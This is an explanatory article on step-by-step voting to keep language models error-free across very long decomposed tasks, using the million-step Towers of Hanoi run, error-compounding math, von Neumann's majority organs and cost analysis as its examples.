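# Voting at every step: redundancy as a remedy for compounding errors in decomposed tasks

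## Why small errors ruin long tasks, and what voting at each step is meant to do

Voting at every step is a method for getting a language model through a long task without a mistake. People now give these models tasks with hundreds or thousands of steps, each of which depends on the ones before. The model gets most steps right, but over a long enough task a mistake is close to certain, and one mistake can spoil everything that follows. The method splits the task into very small steps, has the model do each step several times, and accepts an answer only when it leads every other answer by a set number of votes. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, reported that their system MAKER used this method to complete a puzzle of more than a million moves without an error.

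### How errors compound

Let p be the per-step success rate, the probability that one answer to a step is correct, and let s be the number of steps. If errors at different steps are independent and none are corrected later, the whole task succeeds with probability p^s. A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of finishing 100 steps without an error. Over 1,000 steps, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

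| Per-step success rate | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | practically zero |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | practically zero |
| 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how long a task can be before the chance of success drops to a chosen level. For an even chance, the length is ln(0.5)/ln(p), which gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Each of these gains in accuracy is less than one percentage point and would hardly show on a test made of separate questions, but it multiplies the feasible length by about ten. Even so, to have an even chance of completing a million steps, a model can make only about seven errors per ten million steps.

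The formula is accurate only if its assumptions hold. A model will do better than p^s if it corrects its own mistakes or if the task tolerates a few of them, and worse if its first mistake makes the next more likely.

### The Towers of Hanoi

Much of the evidence comes from the Towers of Hanoi, an old puzzle with three pegs and D disks of different sizes. The disks start in a pile on the first peg, ordered by size with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the pile to the third peg one disk at a time, taking only the top disk of a peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the player must first move the D − 1 smaller ones to the second peg, and then move them again to put them back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 1,023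 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

The puzzle is useful as a test of language models, even though a few lines of ordinary code can solve it. Every move is easy, a simulator can check each one, and the experimenter can lengthen the task by adding disks. Meyerson and colleagues concede that many real tasks tolerate a few errors, but argue that choosing a task that allows no errors forces them to deal with every kind likely to occur in a long run.

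In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to the reasoning models of early 2025, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and had to list every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. Failures began at around eight disks, or 255 moves, and beyond that accuracy fell to almost zero. More surprisingly, accuracy did not improve when the researchers put the solution procedure into the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. The collapse came at roughly the same point.

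Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of limits on reasoning. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the models were reaching limits on the length of their output, or stopping early in anticipation of those limits. The output limit is a weak explanation for Hanoi, because on Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move (a token is a word or a piece of one), 64,000 tokens is enough for twelve or thirteen disks, and most models failed before nine. Lawsen also objected, correctly, that some instances of another puzzle in the set had no solution, but this does not affect the Hanoi results. The third objection is the most useful here. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for fifteen disks, the models wrote correct ones with very high accuracy, though in too few trials for firm statistics. A model that can write this program has the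 procedure for solving the puzzle. The Decoder, a news site, reported that researchers in Spain had repeated the tests, largely confirmed the drop in performance, and disputed Apple's interpretation of it.

### Knowing the plan and carrying it out

Sinha and colleagues distinguish planning, which means deciding which steps to take and in what order, from execution, which means carrying them out. They built a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, answering without a chain of thought, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors by the fifteenth turn.

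The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the experimenters replaced some of the model's past answers in the conversation with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the conversation contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text plausibly tends to continue a text full of errors with more errors. Larger models were no less prone to it. Qwen3 models trained to think before answering did not show it, and cutting older turns out of the prompt reduced it in a model that did. For a single long conversation with a susceptible model, p^s therefore overestimates the chance of success.

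Thinking models also got much further in absolute terms. In a version of the task that supplies all the words at once, GPT-5 could complete 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its score would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. Even at that low rate, it would have no realistic chance of completing a million steps without an error.

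*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also supports the view that these are failures of execution. It describes a Tower of Hanoi test designed to rule out memory, with shuffled disk labels and a prompt that gave an explicit rule for finding the disk to move at each turn. Accuracy collapsed as the list of moves grew, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors build up. The fit does not exclude every other explanation, but it shows that the collapse can be explained without assuming a sudden failure of reasoning.

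These thresholds come mostly from 2025 models and are now dated, but performance still declines as tasks get longer. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three other models on Hanoi and a second puzzle, and found execution still unstable when the prompt included the strategy. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles, and describes the same compounding of local errors on Hanoi. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests newer models on writing code for three-dimensional scenes where one event sets off the next. At thirteen steps on one of these tasks, GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.1 working inside the coding tool Claude Code, scored about a fifth of what they had scored on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it worked inside another coding tool, Codex CLI,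 so the decline depends on the software around a model as well as the model.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which tests 15 frontier models on 77 command-line tasks, likewise attributes part of the difficulty to turning partial progress into reliable completion. The steps in these two benchmarks are larger and more varied than moving a disk, so the results are relevant to the general trend but are weak evidence of where a current model would fail at Hanoi. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, describes it as an open question whether reliability over long tasks scales at all.

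### Split, vote, discard

Voting depends on the fact that a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far. The program running it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Each completed answer is called a sample. Two samples from the same prompt can diverge at any token, and an early difference may lead to a different conclusion. A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws less likely tokens. At zero it always takes the likeliest, and repeated answers are nearly identical. So p is the share of correct answers over many samples. If the errors are random, the correct answer will keep recurring while the wrong ones vary.

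MAKER's first component is atomic decomposition. Each step goes to a separate call of the model, with a prompt that contains only what that step needs. For Hanoi, this means the rules, a procedure, the previous move and the present position of the disks. The model doesn't see the thousands of moves before that, so it cannot condition on mistakes in them. But because the next call has no other source for the position, each answer must give the new position as well as the move, which adds another chance for error.

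Step 10,241 of the million-step run is an example of such a call. Disk 1 is the smallest and disk 20 the largest. The left peg held disks 20, 19, 18, 17, 16, 15, 12 and, on top, 1. The middle peg held only disk 13. The right peg held disk 14, with disks 11 down to 2 above it. The previous move had put disk 1 on the left peg. Under the procedure in the prompt, the next move after moving disk 1 must be the only legal move of another disk. Here, that meant moving disk 2 from the right peg onto disk 13. Some samples gave that answer. Others mistook disk 14, at the bottom of the right peg, for the top disk and moved disk 13 there. That move is illegal because it puts disk 13 on top of the smaller disk 2.

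First-to-ahead-by-k voting settles the disagreement by sampling until one answer has k more votes than any other, where k is called the margin. Suppose k is 3 and the samples come out right, wrong, right, right, right. The correct answer leads by two after the fourth vote and by three after the fifth, so the system accepts it and passes the new position on. If the first three samples had agreed, the system would have stopped there. Votes count towards the same answer only if both the move and the position match exactly. At step 10,241 this rule split the wrong votes, because one wrong sample listed disk 13 at the bottom of the right peg and another listed it at the top.

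The third ingredient is red-flagging, which means discarding any answer that is too long or badly formed and drawing a new one. At step 539,011, one sample treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 was on top of it. It counted three legal moves where the procedure should leave only one, then kept repeating its reasoning until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens in the middle of its final answer. Meyerson and colleagues discard such answers rather than repair their formatting, because they found that a malformed answer often comes from muddled reasoning. Only the vote could catch the errors at step 10,241, because the wrong answers there were short and well formed, accounted for all twenty disks, and would not have been red-flagged.

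Informally, Meyerson and colleagues require that, at every step, the correct answer be likely to appear and no wrong answer be more likely than the correct one. If a wrong answer is more likely, adding votes increases its chance of winning.

In an early trial of voting, Sinha and colleagues sampled Gemma3-12B several times at each turn of their adding task and took the majority answer. The samples together used as many tokens as a single chain-of-thought answer would have. Voting helped only marginally, and far less than letting the model think. This may be because the task ran as one conversation, so the model was still conditioning on its past errors, or because the samples tended to contain the same mistakes. Splitting the task would solve only the first of these problems.

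### Trees of questions

The same arithmetic applies to an older proposal in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. The proposal, from the researcher Paul Christiano, is called HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "Humans Consulting HCH". It imagines a tree of question-answerers, in which a person receives a question and may pass sub-questions to copies of himself, who may do the same. Proponents hope that such a tree could answer questions far beyond any one member while humans still make every judgement. If each answerer passes on two sub-questions, a tree of twenty levels has 1,048,575 members, as many as there are moves in the twenty-disk puzzle. With an error rate of 1%, about ten thousand of them would answer wrongly, and the answer at the top may rest on any of these errors. Proponents therefore have to explain how members higher up would notice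 bad answers from below, or add redundancy, most obviously by voting at each question. Each answerer must also work out how to divide the question, a difficulty that Hanoi with a given procedure leaves out.

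## What the mathematics predicts about reliability and cost

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The problem of getting reliable results from unreliable parts is much older than language models. John von Neumann (1952) worked on it in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a series of lectures published in 1956. He imagined machines made of simple components, which he called organs, joined by wires that carry a 0 or a 1. To control errors, he proposed giving three copies of a circuit the same input and sending their outputs to a majority organ, which passes on whichever value it receives at least twice.

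The majority organ is a component like any other, so it can fail too. Let ε be its error rate and η the error rate of each copy. The chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong is 3η² − 2η³. The final output is wrong if a working organ receives a wrong majority, or if a failing organ receives a right one. Together these have probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If each copy errs 10% of the time and the organ 1% of the time, the output errs 3.7% of the time. Von Neumann worked out what happens to the error rate when this step is repeated many times, as a long computation requires. If the organ's error rate, ε, is below 1/6, the output's error rate settles slightly above ε. If ε is 1/6 or more, the output's error rate approaches one half, which is no better than a coin toss. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) derives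 the same threshold more simply and extends it to larger votes. The threshold rises to about 23% with five inputs and approaches one half as more inputs are added.

Protecting a whole circuit was harder than protecting one vote. The construction that von Neumann could prove correct needed component error rates below 0.73%, and each extra component in the longest chain roughly tripled the size of the machine. A chain of twenty would need about 3.5 billion components. He called this "impractical" and turned to a scheme where a bundle of many wires carries each signal and extra components repeatedly bring the wires closer to agreement.

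MAKER avoids the tripling because an ordinary computer program counts its votes. A language model may err once in a hundred or a thousand answers, but the program practically never errs, so ε is effectively zero and the floor disappears. The system can then pass on a single copy of the winning answer, and the cost of voting adds up from step to step instead of multiplying. Gacs (1989), in *Self correcting two dimensional arrays*, remarked that a computer whose parts are all unreliable needs massive parallelism because the information it stores decays, and that work on serial computers has to assume some part of the machine is free of faults. In MAKER, those parts are the vote-counting program and the memory that holds the position of the disks.

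### A stopping rule based on the lead

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a way to test hypotheses without fixing the number of observations in advance. In his sequential probability ratio test, the observer compares two hypotheses after every observation and stops once the evidence favours one of them by a set factor. Among tests with the same error rates, this one needs the fewest observations on average. Meyerson and colleagues say this motivated their voting rule.

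The connection is easiest to see with two candidate answers, A and B, one of which is correct. Each sample gives the correct answer with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. Suppose A has a votes and B has b. If A is correct, the chance of drawing those votes in that order is p^a · (1 − p)^b. If B is correct, it is p^b · (1 − p)^a. The first is larger than the second by a factor of

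(p/(1 − p))^(a − b)

This factor depends only on the difference between the tallies. At p = 0.9, tallies of 3 to 0 and 10 to 7 both favour A by 729 to 1. Stopping when the evidence reaches a set strength is therefore the same as stopping when one answer leads by a set number of votes, as MAKER does with its margin k.

To find the chance that the correct answer wins, take any sequence of votes that ends with it k votes ahead. If the wrong answer got b votes, the correct one got b + k, and the sequence has probability p^(b+k) · (1 − p)^b. Now swap every vote in the sequence. The result is a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead, and its probability is p^b · (1 − p)^(b+k). It is less likely than the original by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k, whatever b is. Every way of winning has exactly one mirror image of this kind, so the same factor relates the total chance of a wrong result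 to the total chance of a right one. The two chances add up to one, which gives

P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99, a single answer is wrong once in 100 times. A lead of two votes reduces this to once in 9,802, a lead of three to about once in 970,000, and a lead of four to about once in 96 million. Meyerson and colleagues derive the formula from the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players bet against each other until one is bankrupt. No exact formula is known for cases with many different wrong answers, so they analyse what they take to be the worst case, where every error produces the same wrong answer.

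### How the lead and the cost grow

If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all s of them is the chance for one step raised to the power s:

P(task correct) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

Solving for k gives the smallest lead that reaches a target probability t:

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up

The chance of failure is roughly s · ((1 − p)/p)^k while it is small. It grows in proportion to s, but each extra vote of lead divides it by p/(1 − p), so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of s. At p = 0.99, making the task ten times longer adds about half a vote to the required lead. A lead of four is enough for a million steps, and a lead of six is enough for a billion.

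The cost follows from how quickly the lead grows. On average, each sample moves the correct answer's lead by p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. It has to travel a distance of k, so a step takes about k/(2p − 1) samples. This leaves out the rare votes that the wrong answer wins, which hardly matter when the step success rate is high. If one call costs c, the whole task costs about

c · s · k / (2p − 1)

The table gives the predictions for the twenty-disk Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 steps, with a 95% target. The last column shows how many samples a conventional vote of fixed size would need at each step to reach that target.

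| Per-step success rate p | Margin k | Average samples per step | Total calls | Predicted chance of success | Samples per step in a fixed-size vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.1 million | 99.9% | 5 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 4.1 | 4.3 million | 98.9% | 9 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 | 10.5 million | 97.6% | 29 |
| 0.6 | 42 | 210 | 220 million | 95.9% | about 700 |

The predicted chances are above 95% because k has to be a whole number. At p = 0.999, reducing the required lead from three votes to two would lower the chance of success from 99.9% to 35%.

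Raising p from 0.9 to 0.999 cuts the error rate by a factor of 100 but the number of samples needed by a factor of only a little more than three. The number rises steeply as p approaches one half, because a step needs a larger lead and each sample adds less to it on average. At p = 0.51, a step would need a lead of 421 votes and about 21,000 samples.

Meyerson and colleagues suggest choosing the model with the lowest c/p before a large run. This rule comes from how cost grows with s at a fixed p, and it can mislead when the models differ greatly in accuracy. For example, it would favor a model with p = 0.6 over one with p = 0.99 if the less accurate model's calls were half the price. By the full formula, those calls would have to be about one-fiftieth of the price for the less accurate model to cost less overall.

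The predictions are also very sensitive to errors in the estimate of p. Suppose someone measures p as 0.99 and sets k to four. If the true value is 0.98, the chance of finishing falls from 98.9% to 83%. If it is 0.95, the chance is about 1 in 3,000. A slightly larger lead than the formula gives is worth the expense, since going from four to five raises the cost by a quarter.

### Sequential and fixed-size votes

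Sun gives a formula for how large a fixed vote has to be. With a counter that never errs, a majority among 2n + 1 samples brings the error rate of a step below δ if

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(4p(1 − p)))

For the million-step task, δ is about 1 in 20 million. The formula gives 13 samples at p = 0.99 and 35 at p = 0.9. These sample counts are sufficient but not the smallest possible. Summing the binomial probabilities directly gives the lower figures in the table.

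Much of the difference between the table's fixed and sequential columns comes from votes that can no longer change the result, such as those cast after one answer has five of nine. A fixed vote that stops once one answer has a majority needs about 5 samples instead of 9 at p = 0.99, and about 17 instead of 29 at p = 0.9. Lead-based stopping needs fewer still, averaging 4.1 and 10. At p = 0.999 the two stopping rules are practically equal, because nearly every step ends with three identical answers in a row. The choice of stopping rule therefore matters little for an accurate model on easy steps, but becomes important as p falls.

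The sequential rule also has the practical advantage of concentrating samples on steps where the model's answers conflict. It stops after k samples on an easy step and keeps sampling on a contested one. This makes the total cost less predictable, and a step with two about equally likely answers can run for a long time.

### The correct answer need only be the most common one

If there is only one possible wrong answer, the correct answer needs a probability above one half for voting to favor it. If errors are spread across several wrong answers, the correct answer can win with a much lower probability. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. The model is wrong more often than right, but each wrong answer is half as common as the correct one, so adding votes makes the correct answer more likely to win.

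Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove a theorem of this kind. Their subject is the cost of running a harness, the software around a language model that builds its prompts, stores its results and decides when to call it again. They consider a chain of n steps at which up to A different wrong answers are possible. Let γ be the gap between the probability of the correct answer and that of the most common wrong one. If the system draws m samples at a step and takes the most common answer, a given wrong answer will tie with the correct one or beat it with probability at most e^(−mγ²/2). Adding this up over A wrong answers and n steps shows that the whole chain fails with probability at most δ if

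m ≥ (2/γ²) · ln(A·n/δ)

This formula includes the gap but not the correct answer's probability. In the example, γ is 0.2 and A is 3, so about 900 samples per step are enough for the million-step task with δ = 0.05. The number of possible wrong answers has little effect because it is inside the logarithm. With 300 equally likely wrong answers and the same gap, the vote would need about 1,130 samples per step.

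The same holds for the lead-based rule. A wrong answer can win only if it gets k votes ahead of the correct one, and the chance of that is at most (q/p)^k, where q is the wrong answer's probability. In the example this is (1/2)^k for each of the three wrong answers. Requiring a lead of 26 votes keeps their combined chance of winning below the 1 in 20 million allowed per step in a million-step task, and takes somewhat more than 130 samples per step. Applying the single-rival formula to the example would wrongly suggest that voting fails, because it would combine the three wrong answers into one rival with a probability of 0.6. Voting cannot fix a step on which one particular wrong answer does have a probability of 0.6.

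Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which shows how much a better way of counting could save. They construct a tree of depth n in which each node has two branches, one right and one wrong, chosen at random in advance. A call to the model names the right branch with probability 1/2 + γ/2. After a wrong turn, the nodes look exactly like those on the right path, so no later answer reveals the mistake. The solver can take as many samples as it likes at its present node and combine them in any way, but it gets no information about correctness and cannot go back. For γ up to 1/2 and δ up to 1/4, every such solver needs an average of at least

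(n/(4γ²)) · ln(n/(8δ))

calls in total. At p = 0.6 the gap is 0.2, and for the million-step task the bound comes to 92 samples per step. The lead-based rule uses 210. A cleverer rule might therefore save up to about half the cost in this case, but the growth with n · ln n would remain. The bound does not cover values of p above 0.75, where voting is cheap anyway.

### What a checker would change

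The lower bound applies only when the system has no signal of whether an answer is right. If a perfect checker can examine each answer before the system moves on, the system can retry until the checker accepts one. This takes an average of 1/p attempts per step, however long the task is, so the logarithmic factor disappears. At p = 0.6, the average is 1.7 attempts, each with one check, instead of 210 samples.

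Zhao and colleagues analyze a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. Asking it several times and requiring every check to pass helps only if a right answer is more likely to pass than a wrong one. A right answer must also pass every check, so false rejections increase the number of model calls, which grows faster than the length of the task.

The analysis also covers less frequent checking, in which the system carries out several steps, checks the result, and redoes the whole group if the check fails. If a check costs as much as v model calls and the error rate per step, p, is small, the cheapest interval between checks is about √(v/p) steps. Rarer errors and more expensive checks both justify longer intervals.

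To test this, they gave GPT-6 Astra chains of sixteen calculations, each of which multiplied a number by a constant, added another constant and kept the last sixteen digits. The model's error rate was about 4.9% per step, and it finished 51 of 100 chains correctly without any correction. On a fresh set of 100 chains, checking every four steps left one failure and used about 25 model calls per chain. According to the voting formula, a lead of two would meet their 90% target with about 35 calls per chain. The comparison somewhat favors checking, because a program had combined each group's constants into a single formula before the model checked that group, and the 25 calls do not include that work.

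### Discarded answers

Red-flagging is a cheap and imperfect check of the same kind. It throws away some wrong answers that would otherwise have become votes, and some right ones too. If v now stands for the share of answers that survive, Meyerson and colleagues estimate the cost of the task as

c · s · k / (v(2p − 1))

where p is the success rate among the survivors. Discarding answers lowers v, which raises the cost, and it should raise p, which lowers the cost.

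Whether filtering saves money depends mostly on whether it lowers k, the required lead. With p = 0.99 before filtering, the million-step task needs a lead of four and 4.08 samples per step. A filter that removes half of the wrong answers and 1% of the right ones raises p to 0.995. The required lead is still four, and the number of samples per step rises slightly to 4.10, but the chance of finishing rises from 98.9% to 99.9%. A filter that removes 90% of the wrong answers lowers the lead to three and the samples per step to 3.06. These figures assume that every answer costs the same. An answer flagged for being too long costs more than average, although a limit on output length keeps the difference small.

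### Elapsed time

The samples for one step don't depend on each other, so the system can draw them all at once. The steps themselves must run in order, because each one starts from the previous step's result. With enough parallel calls, voting therefore adds little to the elapsed time, which grows in proportion to the number of steps, s.

When the model is accurate, the first batch of samples decides almost every step. At p = 0.999 and k = 3, all three samples agree on the correct answer 99.7% of the time, and only the remaining steps need a second batch. Drawing extra samples in the first batch would make second batches even rarer, but most steps don't need the extra samples. A long chain is still slow. If each call took two seconds, a million sequential steps would take about 23 days, even with the votes at each step run in parallel.

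### Several steps in one call

Meyerson and colleagues also consider having each call handle m steps instead of one, with the system voting on the whole answer. The number of votes to settle falls to s/m, but each call costs m times as much. These two effects cancel, leaving the difficulty of getting two long answers to match.

A sample is entirely correct with probability p^m. As the main rival they take an answer with one particular mistake in it, which has probability (1 − p) · p^(m−1). The correct answer is still ahead of this rival by p to 1 − p, exactly as with single steps, so the necessary lead is about the same. But only a share p^(m−1) of all samples gives either of these two answers. The others contain different mistakes, or several, and contribute nothing. The cost therefore rises by a factor of

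1 / p^(m−1)

At p = 0.99, this factor is about 2.7 for calls of 100 steps and 23,000 for calls of 1,000 steps. It is close to one for short calls or very accurate models. At p = 0.999, it would be about 1.1 for calls of 100 steps.

The penalty comes from treating each long answer as a single vote. If two samples agree on the first sixty moves and differ at the sixty-first, the rule counts them as disagreeing completely. A system that kept the agreed moves and restarted from there would waste less. The formula also assumes that p stays constant throughout a long answer. Sinha and colleagues found models that make more mistakes after seeing their own, and the formula underestimates the penalty for these models.

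The analysis leaves out a cost that favours longer calls. With one call per step, the rules, the procedure and the current state are sent and paid for again at every step. Meyerson and colleagues count input tokens when they estimate actual prices, but when they compare different values of m, the number of steps per call, they assume that the cost of a call is proportional to m.

Adding a fixed charge for each call changes the result. Suppose the repeated text costs as much as five steps' worth of output. The cost per step is then proportional to

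(1 + 5/m) / p^(m−1)

At p = 0.99, this is lowest at about twenty steps per call, at 1.5, compared with 6 for one step per call. At p = 0.999, the best length is about 68 steps. The formula has the same shape as the one for checking at intervals, and the best length again increases as the fixed cost rises and decreases as the error rate rises. Atomic decomposition is therefore the cheapest choice only if the repeated text costs very little or the model is fairly inaccurate. It may still be the right choice for reliability if shorter prompts raise p.

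Zhao and colleagues measured this trade-off by running GPT-6 Astra on 70 chains of sixteen mathematics problems, in which each answer was needed for the next problem. When the model received a whole chain in a single call, it got 65 of the final answers right and used 1,311 input tokens per chain. When each call contained only one problem and the earlier answer it depended on, and a second call checked the result, it got all 70 right and used 3,217 tokens. When each call repeated the full history, it got 67 right and used 35,124 tokens.

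In the single-call runs, GPT-6 Astra got every link right in 64 of the 70 chains. If the errors were independent, its accuracy per problem would be about 99.4%, and the penalty for voting on whole chains would be only 9%. For a model this accurate, voting on each step of a sixteen-step task has little advantage over voting on whole chains. The gap between 65 and 70 is also too small to show firmly that the stepwise method is more reliable, and the checker may account for some of it. The difference in tokens is much clearer. Total input grows with the square of the number of steps when the history is resent, but only in proportion to the number of steps when each call includes just what that step needs. Some providers charge less for text that repeats the opening of an earlier prompt, which narrows the difference in cost. For a made-up chain of 64 steps, this discount reduced the difference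 from a factor of 7.1 to 1.7.

### Where the assumptions are weakest

Exact matching of answers suits Hanoi, where a move and a position have one correct form. In a task with written answers, two correct samples can be worded differently and split the vote. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 90% of the time, but in two equally likely wordings. With k = 8, the system would need about 70 samples, compared with 10 if it counted both wordings as the same answer.

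Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could decide which answers are equivalent. This would solve the wording problem, but the counter could then make errors, and its error rate, von Neumann's ε, would again set a floor on the overall error rate. If the model that compares answers caused a wrong result at one step in a million, a task of a million steps would have only a 37% chance of success, however large the lead.

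A more serious weakness is that the formulas assume every step has the same p, which people will usually estimate by averaging over a sample of steps. But failures come mostly from the worst steps. Suppose that 100 steps of the million-step task with p = 0.999 and k = 3 have p = 0.7. The average success rate is still 99.9% to one decimal place, but the vote at each of those 100 steps is wrong about 7% of the time, and the chance of getting through all of them is about 1 in 2,000. A lead of nine would raise that chance to around 95%, but because the difficult steps aren't known in advance, every step would need that lead, which would take three times as many votes.

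The evidence so far suggests that error rates commonly differ between steps. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of wrong samples varied sharply between the states in their chains of calculations, even though every step was the same kind of arithmetic. They concluded that a single error rate did not describe the data. Meyerson and colleagues report that a few Hanoi steps had much higher error rates than the rest, for no obvious reason, and say the theory must be extended to allow different values of p for different steps.

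The theory also requires the votes at a step to be independent. In von Neumann's bundles of wires, when one wire split into three, all three carried the same error, so a majority vote among them could not correct it. He therefore added a component that shuffled the wires so that each majority organ would receive signals from different sources.

Whether a language model's errors are independent depends partly on the definition. Samples drawn separately from the same prompt, at a temperature above zero, are strictly independent, because the program makes a fresh random choice for each token. But if the prompt's wording or an unusual position of the disks misleads the model, most of the samples at that step may be wrong in the same way. Errors in the whole run then cluster at such steps because p is low there, and more samples from the same prompt cannot raise it.

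## The million-step experiment: design, result and cost

Meyerson and colleagues tried the method on the twenty-disk Towers of Hanoi, and the system made no errors. The run fitted the theory in most respects, but some steps were far harder for the model than the average step, and the formulas do not account for this variation.

### What each call had to do

The prompts came from the tests by Shojaee and colleagues, who had asked a model for the whole list of moves at once. Meyerson and colleagues changed them so that each call made a single move. A prompt contained the rules, an example with three disks, the previous move, the current position and a procedure with two parts:

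- If the last move was not of disk 1, move disk 1 one peg clockwise.
- If the last move was of disk 1, make the only legal move of another disk.

The second part allows only one move. No disk can go on top of disk 1, so the move must be between the other two pegs, and only the smaller of their top disks can go onto the larger. Because the two parts alternate, 524,288 of the steps only move disk 1 to the next peg, and the other 524,287 require the model to find the one legal move that does not involve disk 1. The procedure works for any even number of disks. It is also the one language models most often suggest when the prompt does not include a procedure.

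Each answer had to give the move as three numbers (the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to) and the new position as three lists of disks. Much of the work was copying, because the model had to write out twenty numbers with only one of them in a new place. A copying error made the answer wrong even if the move was right. The models had no tools, so they could not write and run code.

### Calibration on sampled steps

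Before paying for the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated the per-step success rate of several models on a random sample of steps. This was easy because the procedure fixes the correct move at every step, so a program can work out all the positions in advance, put any of them into a prompt and mark the answer. No sampled step needs the output of another, so the researchers could send them to the provider as one batch, which is faster and cheaper than sending them one by one.

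At this stage the researchers allowed answers of up to 2,048 tokens and read them with a lenient program that repaired common formatting mistakes. Some fairly small models that answer without extended reasoning made about as few errors as more advanced reasoning models. Error rates also stayed about the same as the number of disks increased, which was essential to the plan because the twenty-disk puzzle has about a thousand times as many steps as the ten-disk one. Atomic decomposition should have this effect, since a larger puzzle adds a few numbers to each prompt but leaves the work of a step almost unchanged.

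Meyerson and colleagues then checked whether the same steps failed repeatedly. They ran gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, twice on the same 10,000 random steps, and no step failed both times. They took this as a sign that the errors were independent enough for voting to work.

The test is weaker than its size suggests. If the model errs about once in 1,000 steps, each run of 10,000 steps would contain about ten errors. Even if each step that failed in the first run had a 10% chance of failing again, a hundred times the average, the second run would show no repeated failures about 35% of the time. Finding no double failures among 10,000 steps is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 300 double failures in the full puzzle.

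At the measured success rate, a margin of k = 3 was needed for a 95% chance of finishing without an error. This implies that the model made roughly between one error in 4,500 steps and one in 270. A higher error rate would have required a larger margin, and at a lower one a margin of two would have been enough.

### Why a cheap model won

Meyerson and colleagues projected the price of a full run by multiplying the cost of one answer, including its input tokens, by the number of samples that the cost formula requires. Among the proprietary models, gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token and o3-mini made the fewest errors, but gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected total. The open model gpt-oss-20B was cheaper still. They used gpt-4.1-mini anyway, because the run needed millions of calls and OpenAI's service was more dependable than that of together.ai, which hosted the open models.

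mpesce, in *MDAP*, an independent reimplementation on the code-sharing site GitHub, puts the price of the full run with gpt-4.1-mini at about $3,500. With three answers at each step, this is about a tenth of a cent per answer.

The cheap model, gpt-4.1-mini, had the lowest total cost because voting made high accuracy less valuable. A model that errs once in 1,000 steps needs about three answers per step, and a model that never errs would need one. Perfect accuracy can therefore save at most two-thirds of the calls, so a model whose calls cost more than three times as much will always be more expensive overall. Meyerson and colleagues left more expensive reasoning models out of their comparison, and they note that even an infallible one, answering each step only once, would make the run cost more than it did with gpt-4.1-mini. Very cheap models can also cost more overall, because the number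 of votes needed rises steeply as accuracy falls towards one half.

The table below shows how much the choice of open model affects the cost. The token prices are from Meyerson and colleagues. The last column illustrates the cost of asking once at every step, before any voting, assuming 600 input tokens and 500 output tokens per call.

| Model | Size (parameters) | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One call at every step |
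|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | $0.06 | $0.06 | about $70 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20 billion | $0.05 | $0.20 | about $140 |
| Qwen-3 | 235 billion | $0.20 | $0.60 | about $440 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 671 billion | $0.60 | $1.70 | about $1,270 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1 trillion | $1.00 | $3.00 | about $2,200 |

On these assumptions, a call to Llama-3.2-3B costs half as much as a call to gpt-oss-20B, yet gpt-oss-20B had the lowest projected total cost. The models wrote answers of similar length, so the likely explanation is that Llama-3.2-3B was less accurate, and either needed many more votes or was wrong so often that voting could not help.

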